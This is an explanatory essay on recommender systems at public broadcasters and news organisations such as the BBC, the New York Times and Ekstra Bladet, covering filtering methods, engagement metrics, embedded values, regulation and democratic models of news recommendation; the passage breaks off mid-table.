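# Values in recommender systems and their fit with public-service and editorial missions

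## How recommenders work and what public-service and editorial missions ask

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as articles or programmes, for a user. It works from context, such as the page on the screen, the time of day or what the user played last week, so unlike a search engine it needs no typed query. Netflix's rows of suggestions and TikTok's feed are examples. Companies like these did much to develop the methods, in order to sell subscriptions and advertising. Newspapers and public service media have since adopted them. Public service media are broadcasters and their online services with a public-interest remit, usually set in law and publicly funded. These organisations each have a mission, meaning the purposes they have committed to in a charter, a law or an editorial code. The recurring question in this subject is how well software built to hold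 attention can serve such a mission.

*Algorithms and Public Service Media* (Sørensen and Hutchinson, 2018) points out that broadcasters have always recommended programmes through schedules and trailers. A schedule is the same for everyone and anyone can read it, whereas a personalised list goes to one person, based on that person's recorded behaviour, and only the operator can see all the lists together.

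### Why broadcasters and newsrooms took them up

The most obvious reason publishers and broadcasters use recommenders is that they have more material than they can feature. The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page, as a data scientist at the paper explains in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio service, holds more than 200,000 items, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). For that report, the British research institute interviewed staff at the BBC and six other European broadcasters.

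Competition is the other main pressure on public-service broadcasters. *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the BBC's future, reports that more than a quarter of people in the UK no longer watch live television in a normal week, and that among those aged 16 to 34 video sharing has overtaken both streaming and broadcast television. In 2021, the same age group spent more time watching BBC programmes on subscription services (4.7 minutes a day) than on the BBC's own iPlayer (2.5 minutes). Koen Muylaert of the Flemish broadcaster VRT told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a broadcaster can only inspire people who use its products, so "we have to fight for market share". Newsrooms also worry about people who deliberately avoid the news, and editors hope that a more relevant selection will bring them back.

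The institute found that most broadcasters assumed recommenders raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits, that is taken as a sign of value. The academic literature contained little conclusive evidence for this. Nearly everyone the institute interviewed was also sure that audiences expect personalisation, but it found little published evidence for that either.

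Adoption was also partial. In a 2020 survey by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, at least 18 members used recommenders for video, at least 10 for audio and at least 7 for news. Editors still chose the vast majority of what those services displayed. By 2024, algorithms helped to fill nearly half of the New York Times home page.

### From catalogue to screen

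Suppose a listener, Anna, opens BBC Sounds. Between the catalogue and her screen lie four stages.

Candidate selection narrows the catalogue to a smaller pool. In the version of the Sounds recommender that ran in summer 2021, much of this narrowing came from business rules, which are hand-written instructions that remove, limit or promote certain items. The rules took into account how recent a programme was and whether it was still available, excluded some genres and radio brands, and allowed only one episode per series.

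Scoring then gives each remaining candidate a number, usually an estimate of how likely Anna is to play it.

Re-ranking means reordering the scored list to meet a further goal, though the same step often removes items too. On Sounds, a second set of rules used Anna's history to remove what she had already heard, as well as local radio and programmes in particular languages if she had never played any. This is sensible, since few people in Cornwall want Radio Cumbria, but it also keeps local stations from listeners who haven't yet discovered them.

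Display determines how many items appear, where they appear on the page, and what label and picture each one has. If a row shows only four items on a phone, the item ranked ninth is hardly recommended at all.

The New York Times describes its recommendation process in three steps: pooling, ranking and finishing. Editors pick the pool by hand or write the query that fills it. For ranking, the Times often uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries out stories, records which ones readers click, and gives more places to those that do well, adjusting for a reader's location or reading history. The team can combine that ranking with a score for editorial importance, which either comes directly from editors or is based on how long a story held a prominent place on the home page. In the finishing step, editors can pin a story to the top, and filters move stories the reader has already read further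 down.

Even the timing of a refresh needed editorial judgement. The simplest rule is to remove any story that a reader has seen several times without clicking. The team worried that the page might then change too quickly for frequent visitors, while occasional visitors might see the same stories again on much later visits. The software now counts views close together as one, and replaces a story after a set period however rarely the reader visits. Home page editors choose both intervals with the help of live tests.

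### Two ways to guess what someone will like

Most scoring uses one of two ideas, or a mixture of both. Here is a made-up example with five tagged programmes and three listeners.

| | *Glaciers* (science, nature) | *Polar Voyages* (history, nature) | *Harbour* (drama) | *Quiz Night* (comedy) | *Ocean Currents* (science, nature; new today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | played | played | | | |
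| Ben | played | played | played | | |
| Carla | played | | | played | |

Content-based filtering recommends items whose descriptions resemble those of items the user has already chosen. Both programmes Anna has played are tagged "nature", and the tags "science" and "history" appear once each. *Ocean Currents* matches on nature and science, so it scores three (two for nature and one for science), while *Harbour* and *Quiz Night* match no tags and score zero.

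Collaborative filtering ignores the tags and compares what people have played. Ben has played two of the same programmes as Anna, and Carla has played one. *Harbour*, which Ben played, therefore gets two points, and *Quiz Night*, which Carla played, gets one. The system recommends *Harbour* to Anna, a drama that no tag would have led her to. *Ocean Currents* scores zero because nobody has played it yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it affects new users as well as new programmes.

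A common refinement, matrix factorisation, reduces everyone's plays to a short list of numbers for each person and each programme. If Anna's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, and those of *Harbour* are 0.7 and 0.5, multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives a score of 0.73. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean. An engineer looking at the results might decide that the first number stands for a taste for cold places, or might find no meaning in it.

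The Ada Lovelace Institute found European public broadcasters using collaborative filtering, content-based filtering, and hybrids of the two. Collaborative filtering needs a long record of behaviour and favours programmes that already have an audience. Content-based filtering works well only if programmes are well tagged, and the broadcasters' staff consistently complained that their tags were patchy.

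### How developers judge the result

Offline testing uses past data: the developer hides the last few items each person played, has the software rank the catalogue based on the rest of that person's history, and checks how high the hidden items rank. A standard score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each hidden item earns credit, with less credit for lower positions, and the total is divided by the best possible total to give a score between 0 and 1. With one hidden programme and the usual discount, a list that ranks it first scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5, while a list without it scores 0.

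Contests helped make this kind of accuracy the field's standard measure. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered a million dollars for software that predicted film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. But records of what people played only include what an editor or an earlier recommender had made available to them. A system that suggests a neglected documentary therefore gets no credit for it in offline tests, even if viewers would have loved it. Offline scores also often fail to predict how well a system does with real users.

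An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a live system, and the team compares what they do, using measures such as click-through rate, viewing time and retention. Click-through rate is the share of displayed recommendations that users click, so 30 clicks on 1,000 recommendations make 3%. Viewing time is the total minutes users spend watching. Retention is the share of users who are still returning or paying after a period such as a month.

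Commercial services had good reasons to choose these measures. Netflix measures its success by subscribers, and a service funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so the measures are closely tied to revenue. They are also easy to collect, since the service already logs clicks. Each is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, and a team that tunes its software to a proxy has in effect adopted it as a value. Public broadcasters have their own proxies, such as audience reach, value for money and satisfaction surveys. These are further from the goal than commercial proxies are from revenue, because public value, as the Ada Lovelace Institute stresses, is a quality that somebody first has to translate into a number.

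### What a public-service remit asks

The BBC is the best-documented case. The UK government's *BBC Charter*, in force since 2017, defines its mission as acting in the public interest and serving all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. The Charter details this mission in five public purposes: to provide impartial news and information; to support learning for people of all ages; to produce creative, high-quality and distinctive output; to serve the diverse communities of the UK's nations and regions; and to reflect the UK to the world.

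The details under these headings matter more for a recommender than the headings themselves. The BBC should encourage people "to explore new subjects", whereas both kinds of filtering start from what people already chose. It should take creative risks "even if not all succeed", but a risky new programme has no record of plays. It should raise awareness of alternative viewpoints and bring people together for shared experiences, which is hard when each person sees a different page. Another article makes the BBC independent in the times and manner in which it supplies its output, which on a natural reading includes the order of items in a recommendation row.

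The wording may change soon, because the charter expires on 31 December 2027. The government's consultation paper proposes to reaffirm the mission while reviewing much else. TVBEurope's *UK government launches BBC Charter Review, considers future of the licence fee* notes that this includes a possible new duty to drive economic growth. Chivers (2026), in *A blueprint for permanent decline*, replies that ministers must first show what the present mission lacks. He adds that the previous charter listed bringing the public the benefit of new communications technology as one of its purposes, and that the current charter moved it to a separate clause. The government was still finalising its proposals on 1 October 2026, when a committee of MPs published its own plan in the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026).

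Other countries word their remits differently, but EBU members have all committed themselves to six core values.

| Value | What members commit to, in brief |
|---|---|
| Universality | Reach every part of society; create a public sphere where people can form their own opinions |
| Independence | Keep free of political, commercial and other influence; act in the audience's interest |
| Excellence | Work to high standards of integrity and quality; enrich audiences |
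| Diversity | Offer a plurality of genres, views and people |
| Accountability | Publish guidelines, explain choices, correct mistakes |
| Innovation | Develop new formats and technologies, and new links with audiences |

Universality is a difficult public-service value for recommenders because it means both reaching everybody and giving everybody something in common. One radio channel could serve both aims. John Reith, who led the BBC in its early years, spoke of the genius and the fool listening "simultaneously". The aims began to separate in 1945, when the BBC launched the Light Programme as an entertaining alternative to its serious Home Service and started an argument about whether to give people what they want or what they need. Personalisation separates them further, because a recommender may win back young viewers but leave them with little that their neighbours have seen.

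Impartiality raises a similar problem of scale. The BBC's guidelines define it as "due" impartiality, adequate and appropriate to the subject and the audience, and apply it across the whole output over a suitable period, so that no significant strand of thought is under-represented. Editors can meet that standard over a month of programmes, but a listener whose recommendations draw on a narrow range of those programmes may still get a lopsided selection, even though every programme in it complied.

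### What an editorial code asks

A commercial newsroom has purposes, though no charter. In slides from *News in the Age of Algorithmic Recommendation*, Rockwell, then the New York Times's technology chief, gives the paper's purpose as "We seek the truth and help people understand the world." Editorial codes typically turn such purposes into rules on accuracy, fairness, corrections and independence from advertisers. Most of those rules govern how journalists make a story, while editors have traditionally used their own judgement to decide who sees it.

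Scholars describe that judgement through news values, the criteria that influence which events become news and how prominent they are. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the classic list of twelve in 1965, from Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. That list and later ones include impact, proximity, conflict, negativity and the involvement of powerful people or countries. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill later added celebrity and, for the online era, how likely people are to share a story.

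These lists record what editors do, not always what they ought to do. Celebrity and conflict already attract clicks. The duty to show people what they should know, such as a dull but consequential change to pension law, is a separate commitment, and it is the one most likely to be lost when a ranking is trained on clicks. Newsrooms have long had a routine for deciding what people should know. *NewsHomepages* (2025), a study of how news sites lay out their home pages, describes the daily Page One meeting at which senior New York Times editors chose the most important stories for the next day's paper, and the home page meetings that followed in the digital era. Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2019) counts this judgement among a subscription paper's critical selling points.

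### Closed catalogues and anonymous visitors

Public-service and editorial organisations have more control over their catalogues than social platforms do. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes three kinds of recommending. In open recommending, items come from users or automatic collection and are not individually approved, as on YouTube and TikTok. In curated recommending, the service approves items that mostly come from outside, as on Netflix and Spotify. In closed recommending, the service made or commissioned everything itself. All the public broadcasters in the institute's study were closed, as are most news sites, so an editor or commissioner has approved every item before the software recommends it. That approval largely keeps out hate speech and fabrication, which take up much of a platform's effort, and leaves the recommender to select from items the organisation was willing to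 publish.

Many visitors, especially to news sites, are not logged in. The service may have only the current article, the visitor's rough location and the time of day, with no record of earlier visits. Collaborative filtering then has little data to use, so these visitors tend to get popular items, items similar to the current page, or editors' picks. Retention is also hard to measure, because a reader who uses a phone in the morning and a laptop in the evening looks like two people.

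## Finding the values already built into a recommender

An embedded value is a preference for some outcomes over others that is built into a system's design, whether or not anyone intended it. In everyday speech, values belong to people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of values as what a person or group considers important in life. Software doesn't consider anything important, but if a developer writes a formula that raises an article's score for clicks and not for its relevance to next week's election, every reader gets a page arranged as if only clicks mattered.

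A recommender's intended purpose, the results it rewards and its actual effects can all differ, so anyone judging it has to look at each separately. The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet has made an unusual amount of this information public. It wanted AI to give readers "a wider, deeper, and richer news experience" and to fit its editorial values, according to *How Denmark's Ekstra Bladet used AI to boost subscriptions* (2025) from WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association. But when the newspaper released its reading logs for an open contest in 2024, the main score rewarded only accurate predictions of which article a reader would click. The best entries recommended very different mixes of articles. One recommended mostly news, crime and personal finance, and another mostly entertainment and music, though the rules asked for neither mix.

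Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) is the classic account of how such preferences get into software. They call a system biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, and they sort bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people behind the system, for example when a ranking learns from years of front pages that seldom covered one region. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, as when a model that reads only text cannot judge a photo essay. Emergent bias appears in use, for instance when a recommender tuned on middle-aged subscribers starts serving teenagers. Nobody can find it by reading the code before launch. Embedded values are a wider class than bias, since they include preferences an organisation would defend, such as one for recent news, but the three origins are still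 a useful guide to where to look for them.

### An inventory in eight steps

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by the builders of a live news recommender, argues that the quality of what readers receive depends on much more than the model that does the scoring. An inventory of a recommender's values therefore follows an item from the catalogue to the decision to launch. At each point, people who know the system write down what counts as success and what goes unseen.

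| Point | What counts as success | What may go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Someone published and tagged the item | Subjects nobody commissioned; items with poor tags |
| Behaviour logged | The user did something the software records | People who stopped visiting |
| Training label (what marks an example as a good recommendation) | Often, a click | Why the user clicked; readers for whom the headline was enough |
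| Objective (the number that training tries to raise) | Correct predictions of the label | Anything without a term in the formula |
| Candidate selection | The item entered the pool for scoring | Items outside the pool, however well they would have scored |
| Business rules | The item passed every rule | Items that a forgotten rule removes |
| Page layout | The item got a place where people look | Whether the item or its position earned the click |
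| Launch metric | The new version beat the old one in a test | Effects that take longer than the test |

The log of readers' activity limits which values a developer can build into a recommender. The Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), from the news aggregator MSN News, records only a user number, an article number and a time for each event, as Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) point out in *EB-NeRD*. A developer working with MIND therefore cannot reward reading time, even if an editor asks for it. MIND was used in 57% of recent papers on developing news recommendation models, according to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025). Ekstra Bladet's own log also records reading time, how far the reader scrolled, the device and, for some users, age and gender. However, the published version leaves out anyone with fewer than five clicks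 in three weeks, which excludes the occasional readers a publisher might most want to win over.

A richer log still needs interpreting. If older people read more slowly, Stray and colleagues note, reading time will overstate how satisfied they are.

Embedded values are easiest to see in an objective that adds up several predicted actions, because each action has a weight. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on X, formerly Twitter, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Considerations without a weight can affect the ranking only if they are added some other way. *Designing What's News*, an ethnography of a newsroom building a personalisation algorithm, describes editors struggling to add timeliness and localness to software that started from a spreadsheet of past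 clicks.

Candidate selection can change the mix of articles before any model runs. Vrijenhoek (2023), in *Do you MIND?*, counted the articles in each category at each stage of Microsoft's dataset. Lifestyle made up 4.4% of all articles but 17% of the candidates, while sport fell from 31% to 16% and news from 30% to 23%. Microsoft's paper on the dataset does not explain how the company chose the candidates. Business rules can have a similar effect. BBC Sounds, for example, had a rule that removed local radio for anyone who had never played it.

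Page layout makes clicks harder to interpret. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a field test on the Swiss site swissinfo.ch in which moving the recommendation box could substantially change its click-through rate. Ekstra Bladet shuffled the order of articles in its published log so that a model could not learn their positions. But readers had clicked on the unshuffled page, so the logged clicks still favor articles that appeared near the top.

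The metric used to choose which version of a recommender to launch can override all the earlier choices. A team may train its software for variety but still select for clicks if it keeps whichever version gets the most. *The Case for Public Service Recommender Algorithms*, which Fields, Jones and Cowlishaw wrote when all three worked at the BBC, cites the media scholar Karin van Es for the same warning.

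### Changing one setting

The inventory shows where values may have entered the recommender. To see how much difference each one makes, the team keeps the catalogue, users and date fixed, changes one setting, runs the ranking again and compares the two lists.

Here is an invented example with two articles, each displayed 1,000 times.

| | Clicks | Average reading time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
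| Article A | 80 | 20 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| Article B | 30 | 6 minutes | 180 minutes |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, and ranking by total reading time puts B first. The team could combine the two by scoring each article as clicks + *w* × minutes, where *w* is the weight given to a minute of reading. The articles tie when 80 + 26.7*w* = 30 + 180*w*, which gives *w* ≈ 0.33. B therefore ranks first if a minute of reading is worth more than about a third of a click, but the team can't determine whether it is from the data in the table.

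Neither metric measures whether readers learned anything. A might announce a bridge closure, which readers can understand in 20 seconds. B might explain a pension reform so poorly that people read it twice and still didn't understand it, or some of its six minutes might have been recorded while phones were left open with nobody reading.

The same thing happens with real articles. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024), the report on the Ekstra Bladet contest, compares two rankings of 250 new articles, one by clicks and one by reading time. The five most clicked were two sports stories and one each from crime, news and personal finance. The top five by reading time were three news stories, one crime story and one on personal finance. Yet the two rankings predicted clicks almost equally well, scoring 59.7 and 59.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Five articles are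 a tiny sample, but a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the choice between clicks and reading time hardly mattered.

### Similar accuracy, different content

The contest itself, which attracted 145 teams, produced larger differences. For each page view in the log, the software had to rank the articles from most to least likely to be clicked. The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage of pairs of one clicked and one ignored article in which the software ranked the clicked article higher. The organisers then gave every entry the same 250 new articles and recorded its top five for each of 200,000 simulated visits. The table shows Kruse and colleagues' results for the three leading teams, with categories as percentages of all recommendations.

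| | Winner | Runner-up | Third place | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 50.0 |
| News | 41.6 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Sport | 15.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| Entertainment | 4.5 | 36.4 | 22.3 | 8.4 |
| Music | 2.2 | 33.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Auto-generated articles | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 38.0 |

The winner recommended ten times as much news as the runner-up, with an accuracy advantage of about one point.

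That comparison has several weaknesses. Some of the data included information from the future, such as how popular an article would become. In the teams' own tests without this information, the winner scored 77.0 and the runner-up 82.2, so their accuracy may not have been so close, although the teams ran these tests in different ways. The teams also prepared their data differently, and each method ran only once. The most useful evidence may therefore come from the three models that the winning team combined. Kruse and colleagues analysed the entries and found that these models scored between 88.1 and 88.6 separately, but news made up 13%, 40% and 46% of their recommendations.

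They also found that the 32 most accurate entries gave women, on average, 6.3 percentage points less sport than men and 2.6 points more entertainment. This may reflect what these readers like or what earlier front pages led them to click, and the log cannot show which. The figures for women come from only 5,030 users, compared with 28,404 for men.

The contrast was milder on Microsoft's dataset. Vrijenhoek compared LSTUR and NRMS, the two models that Microsoft's researchers had found most accurate. NRMS put a news story first in 28% of lists, compared with 22% for LSTUR. It put a food and drink story first in 15%, compared with 10% for LSTUR. Over the top eight places the two models were almost identical, partly because a quarter of the lists had ten candidates or fewer, which left little room to differ.

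The share of soft news, which here means everything except the news and finance categories, rose at each stage, from 64% of the catalogue to 70% of the candidates, 73% of the clicks and 74–75% of the recommendations. The models were trained to reproduce the clicks, and they roughly did. The largest increase came earlier, in candidate selection, which the models did not control. These figures cover a single day in November 2019 on one aggregator. In a later doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) blames arbitrary design choices for the results at both Ekstra Bladet and Microsoft.

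### Popularity bias and feedback loops

Popularity bias is a ranking's tendency to give already popular items more exposure than their appeal to each user would justify. Recommending popular items is an easy way to be fairly accurate. In the Ekstra Bladet contest, offering everyone the most-clicked articles scored 59.7, while NRMS, a neural network designed for news, scored 61.0. But the most-clicked method recommended the same five articles to everyone and never recommended the other 245.

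A feedback loop arises when a recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. Suppose programmes A and B are equally appealing, and one in ten people who see either will click. On Monday each is displayed 50 times, and by luck A gets six clicks and B gets four. The recommender then favours A, displaying it 90 times on Tuesday and B only 10 times. At the expected click rate, A gets nine more clicks and B gets one more. A now has 15 clicks to B's 5, so it looks three times as popular. Dividing clicks by displays removes most of this illusion, since the rates are 10.7% for A and 8.3% for B. But B may never be displayed often enough to catch up. This is one reason for methods like the New York Times's contextual bandit, which keeps trying out stories.

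The arithmetic shows that feedback loops can happen, but it is less clear how much they narrow what people see in practice. Stray and colleagues cite several simulations in which optimising for engagement drove users towards narrower selections. They also cite studies of real news services in which personalised selections were about as diverse as those of human editors, and different users received much the same news. The Ekstra Bladet contest provides no evidence on this question, because its 250 articles stayed the same whatever users clicked.

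### The argument that engagement is a poor proxy

Critics of engagement-based ranking often combine several claims that need different kinds of support. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. An engagement-based recommender ranks items by how likely people are to act on them, for example by clicking, watching or replying.
2. What people act on sometimes differs from what they would, on reflection, call worth their time.
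3. The differences follow a pattern: some kinds of item, such as those that provoke anger, regularly get more action than people think they deserve.
4. Ranking by a proxy favours the items for which the proxy most overstates the goal.
5. The organisation's goal is closer to people's considered judgement, or to what the public needs, than to the actions themselves.
6. Ranking by engagement therefore gives people too much of some things and too little of others, measured against that goal.

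The first premise is true by definition. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that some proxy is unavoidable, because a goal as broad as entertainment can't determine which of two posts to display. The second premise is hard to deny but would do little harm alone, since random mismatches would tend to cancel out over millions of clicks. The third premise, that the mismatches lean in one direction, needs evidence.

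The fourth is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. Teachers judged by exam results, for example, start teaching to the test. Likewise, the ten most-clicked articles out of a thousand will include some good ones, but also a disproportionate number with misleading headlines.

A commercial service whose goal is advertising revenue can reasonably reject the fifth premise, but a public broadcaster or a newsroom that takes its editorial code seriously can't.

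### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best-known test of the second and third premises is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

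The chronological list makes the test much stronger. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes a common objection to audits, that an algorithm may merely reflect what its users like. Here both lists belonged to the same person and already reflected whom that person chose to follow. The survey question strengthens the test further, since somebody might follow an account and still want only some of its tweets.

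These are the differences between the engagement-based and chronological lists, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied within the chronological list.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
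| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The study supports the third premise for political tweets, where the ranking selected angrier and more hostile material and people said they wanted it less. The evidence for tweets in general goes against the premise, because people slightly preferred what the ranking chose. Given the result in the fifth row, the study does not prove that engagement and value always conflict.

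Other reasons for caution are that the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and that the study captured one moment, so it cannot show lasting effects. A news site's catalogue also contains far fewer insults than Twitter, so an editor shouldn't expect effects of the same size. The pattern should still worry newsrooms and public broadcasters, because some of their most serious duties concern politics.

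More recent work suggests that some kinds of engagement are better proxies for people's values than others. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, using software to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. They compared these with each user's stated values by rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Since the ranking gives replies heavy weight, arguing with a post could bring more posts to argue with. This is still a hypothesis, because the data on individual engagement came from 961 actions by 149 people,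 and few of those actions were replies.

### The case for taking clicks seriously

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, with some reason. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people like to give respectable ones, such as saying they want more documentaries. Clicks also come from every user every day, whereas surveys reach a small fraction of them. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. It would be condescending to treat all of that time as a mistake.

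Content also serves nobody if it goes unused, which was Koen Muylaert's point about VRT's fight for market share. Fields and colleagues argue for a distinctive public-service approach but accept that public service media need mass appeal to be legitimate. Vrijenhoek notes that clicks rose substantially after Ekstra Bladet introduced its recommenders, as readers who might have left the site went on to further articles. In a 2024 survey, almost 40% of people said they avoided at least some news, so keeping a reader for another article has value even for a newsroom that doesn't care about advertising. According to research that Vrijenhoek cites, even soft news may lead some people to participate more actively in politics.

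This reply is a good argument against ignoring clicks but a weaker one for ranking by clicks alone. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but it is little evidence of what the article did for them afterwards. Like offline tests, clicks also provide no evidence about programmes that never appeared on the page.

Ranking by survey answers instead of clicks can also conflict with an editorial mission. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. The new lists contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents among the 20. Still, a list like that would fit poorly with the BBC's duty to raise awareness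 of alternative viewpoints, even though it was closer to what people had asked for.

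## Deciding what the recommender should serve, and who decides

Twitter users' stated wishes conflict with the BBC's duty to raise awareness of alternative viewpoints, and more data would not show which should take priority. Somebody has to decide what the recommender is for. For public broadcasters, legislators and regulators have already made part of that decision.

### Duties that already bind broadcasters

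Germany regulates its broadcasters' recommenders by law. The sixteen states govern broadcasting through a joint media treaty. A reform that took effect on 1 December 2025 rewrote the treaty's section on the public broadcasters ARD (a network of regional stations), ZDF and Deutschlandradio. The current text, published by Bavaria's media regulator, BLM, contains several rules on recommendation.

- The broadcasters must set up a joint company to run a shared technical platform. Its recommenders should use little personal data, and should make possible an open process of opinion-forming and a broad discourse that serves the common good.
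- The first page of each portal should make the whole breadth of the remit visible, which means culture, education, information and advice, as well as entertainment with a public-service profile.
- That page should also recommend content on other public-service portals, and personalisation should give users direct access to content across them.

The German verb is *sollen*, "should", which in legal texts normally means a duty that allows exceptions. Viewers can't sue over the rules for the first page because the treaty states that these rules serve only the public interest and give third parties no rights. Instead, each broadcaster's supervisory board monitors whether it fulfils its remit, and a new council of six independent experts, the Medienrat, reports every two years on how well the broadcasters fulfil the remit together. If the council finds shortcomings, the broadcasters have to discuss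 remedies, which the council assesses in its next report. The draft amendment in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) leaves the rules on recommendation unchanged. State leaders plan to sign it by January 2027.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, sets the result the BBC must achieve and lets the BBC choose the method. The main document, *Operating licence for the BBC’s UK Public Services* (2023), is Ofcom's first comprehensive set of requirements for the BBC's online services. The March 2024 version requires iPlayer and Sounds each to make recent news, current affairs and original UK programmes "easily discoverable". The BBC must do the same for its online informal learning material. informitv's *Ofcom sets new BBC licence terms* (2023), a trade press report, explains discoverability as enabling users to find new and important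 content that they might otherwise miss.

Ofcom regulates news on broadcast television by the hour, requiring BBC One to show at least 1,520 hours of network news a year, including at least 280 at peak times. The condition for iPlayer sets no such number, so it is hard to say whether placing a bulletin in the sixth row complies. The BBC must publish its planned steps each year, explain significant changes, and later report whether it took those steps. Ofcom can order it to fix a breach or fine it up to £250,000. The BBC's Board sets its strategy, so the Board is primarily responsible for the goals of its recommenders.

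### From a clause to a test

"Promote diverse content" is a poor goal for a recommender because no result would count as failing it. The German reform tries to prevent goals like this. According to the official explanation in Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Siebter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), the broadcasters must define goals for each service in a form that they can check, and then check them regularly. The treaty gives six criteria:

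1. availability and accessibility
2. use by the intended audiences
3. effect on opinion-forming and public discourse
4. balance and variety of subjects and opinions
5. the contribution of each kind of content, such as culture or advice
6. innovation

The scheme still includes engagement. The explanation lists audience ratings, number of plays and viewing time as possible measures of use, which is only one of six criteria. For another criterion, effect, it suggests asking whether a service puts events in context, prompts debate or is easy to understand. Click logs don't record any of this. The explanation lets the broadcasters choose the exact measures.

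A testable goal specifies which items count, where they must appear, for whom, how often and over what period. Naming the person who must act if the recommender misses the goal also helps. Here are three invented examples.

| Duty | A goal specific enough to test | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| German treaty: the first page should make the whole remit visible | Each week, 95% of first pages contain at least one item from each of the five kinds of content | Whether each user's page must have this breadth, or only the portal as a whole |
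| BBC licence: recent news must be easy to discover | On a phone, the latest bulletin is in the top two rows on 99% of visits, logged in or not | How far down a page something can be and still be easy to find |
| A newspaper's promise to tell readers what they need to know | Anyone who visits three times in a week sees every story that editors marked as essential | Who marks the stories, and how many they may mark |

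The right-hand column is the most important. Neither the legal text nor the editorial code gives those answers, and if nobody else supplies them, a developer facing a deadline will.

### Four models of a recommender's democratic role

Some of the missing answers depend on what kind of democracy the organisation wants to support. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, described four kinds in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019).

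In the liberal model, people are the best judges of their own interests, so a recommender should help each reader find what that reader wants and otherwise leave them alone. In the participatory model, citizens should take part in public life, so a recommender should give everyone what they need to do so, in a form they can follow, and reflect the main groups and views in society. In the deliberative model, good decisions come from people weighing reasons together, so readers need to see the same issues, with equal room for opposing arguments and a calm tone. In the critical model, public debate already favours the powerful, so a recommender should give extra prominence to people who seldom get a hearing, even if they are angry. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, note that commercial services are less likely to adopt the critical model, so public service media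 could partly fill the gap.

Suppose it is the Tuesday before a general election. Maja, who reads mostly about football and housing, opens a news site whose front page has room for three of these seven stories:

- **Captain:** the national team's captain is injured
- **Transfers:** rumours about which players are moving clubs
- **Rents:** what each party's housing plan would do to rents
- **Voting:** a plain-language guide to casting a vote
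- **Pensions:** seven parties answer the same three questions
- **Carers:** foreign care workers who pay taxes but cannot vote
- **Steps:** a furious column by a wheelchair user about polling stations with stairs

The table shows what each model might choose, and how it would settle two further questions.

| Model | Maja's three stories | Should her neighbour see the same ones? | What about the fury in *Steps*? |
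|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | *Captain*, *Rents*, *Transfers* | Only if their tastes match | It matters only if it puts Maja off |
| Participatory | *Voting*, *Rents*, *Pensions* | Mostly, though perhaps in simpler or more detailed versions | Useful if it gets people to act |
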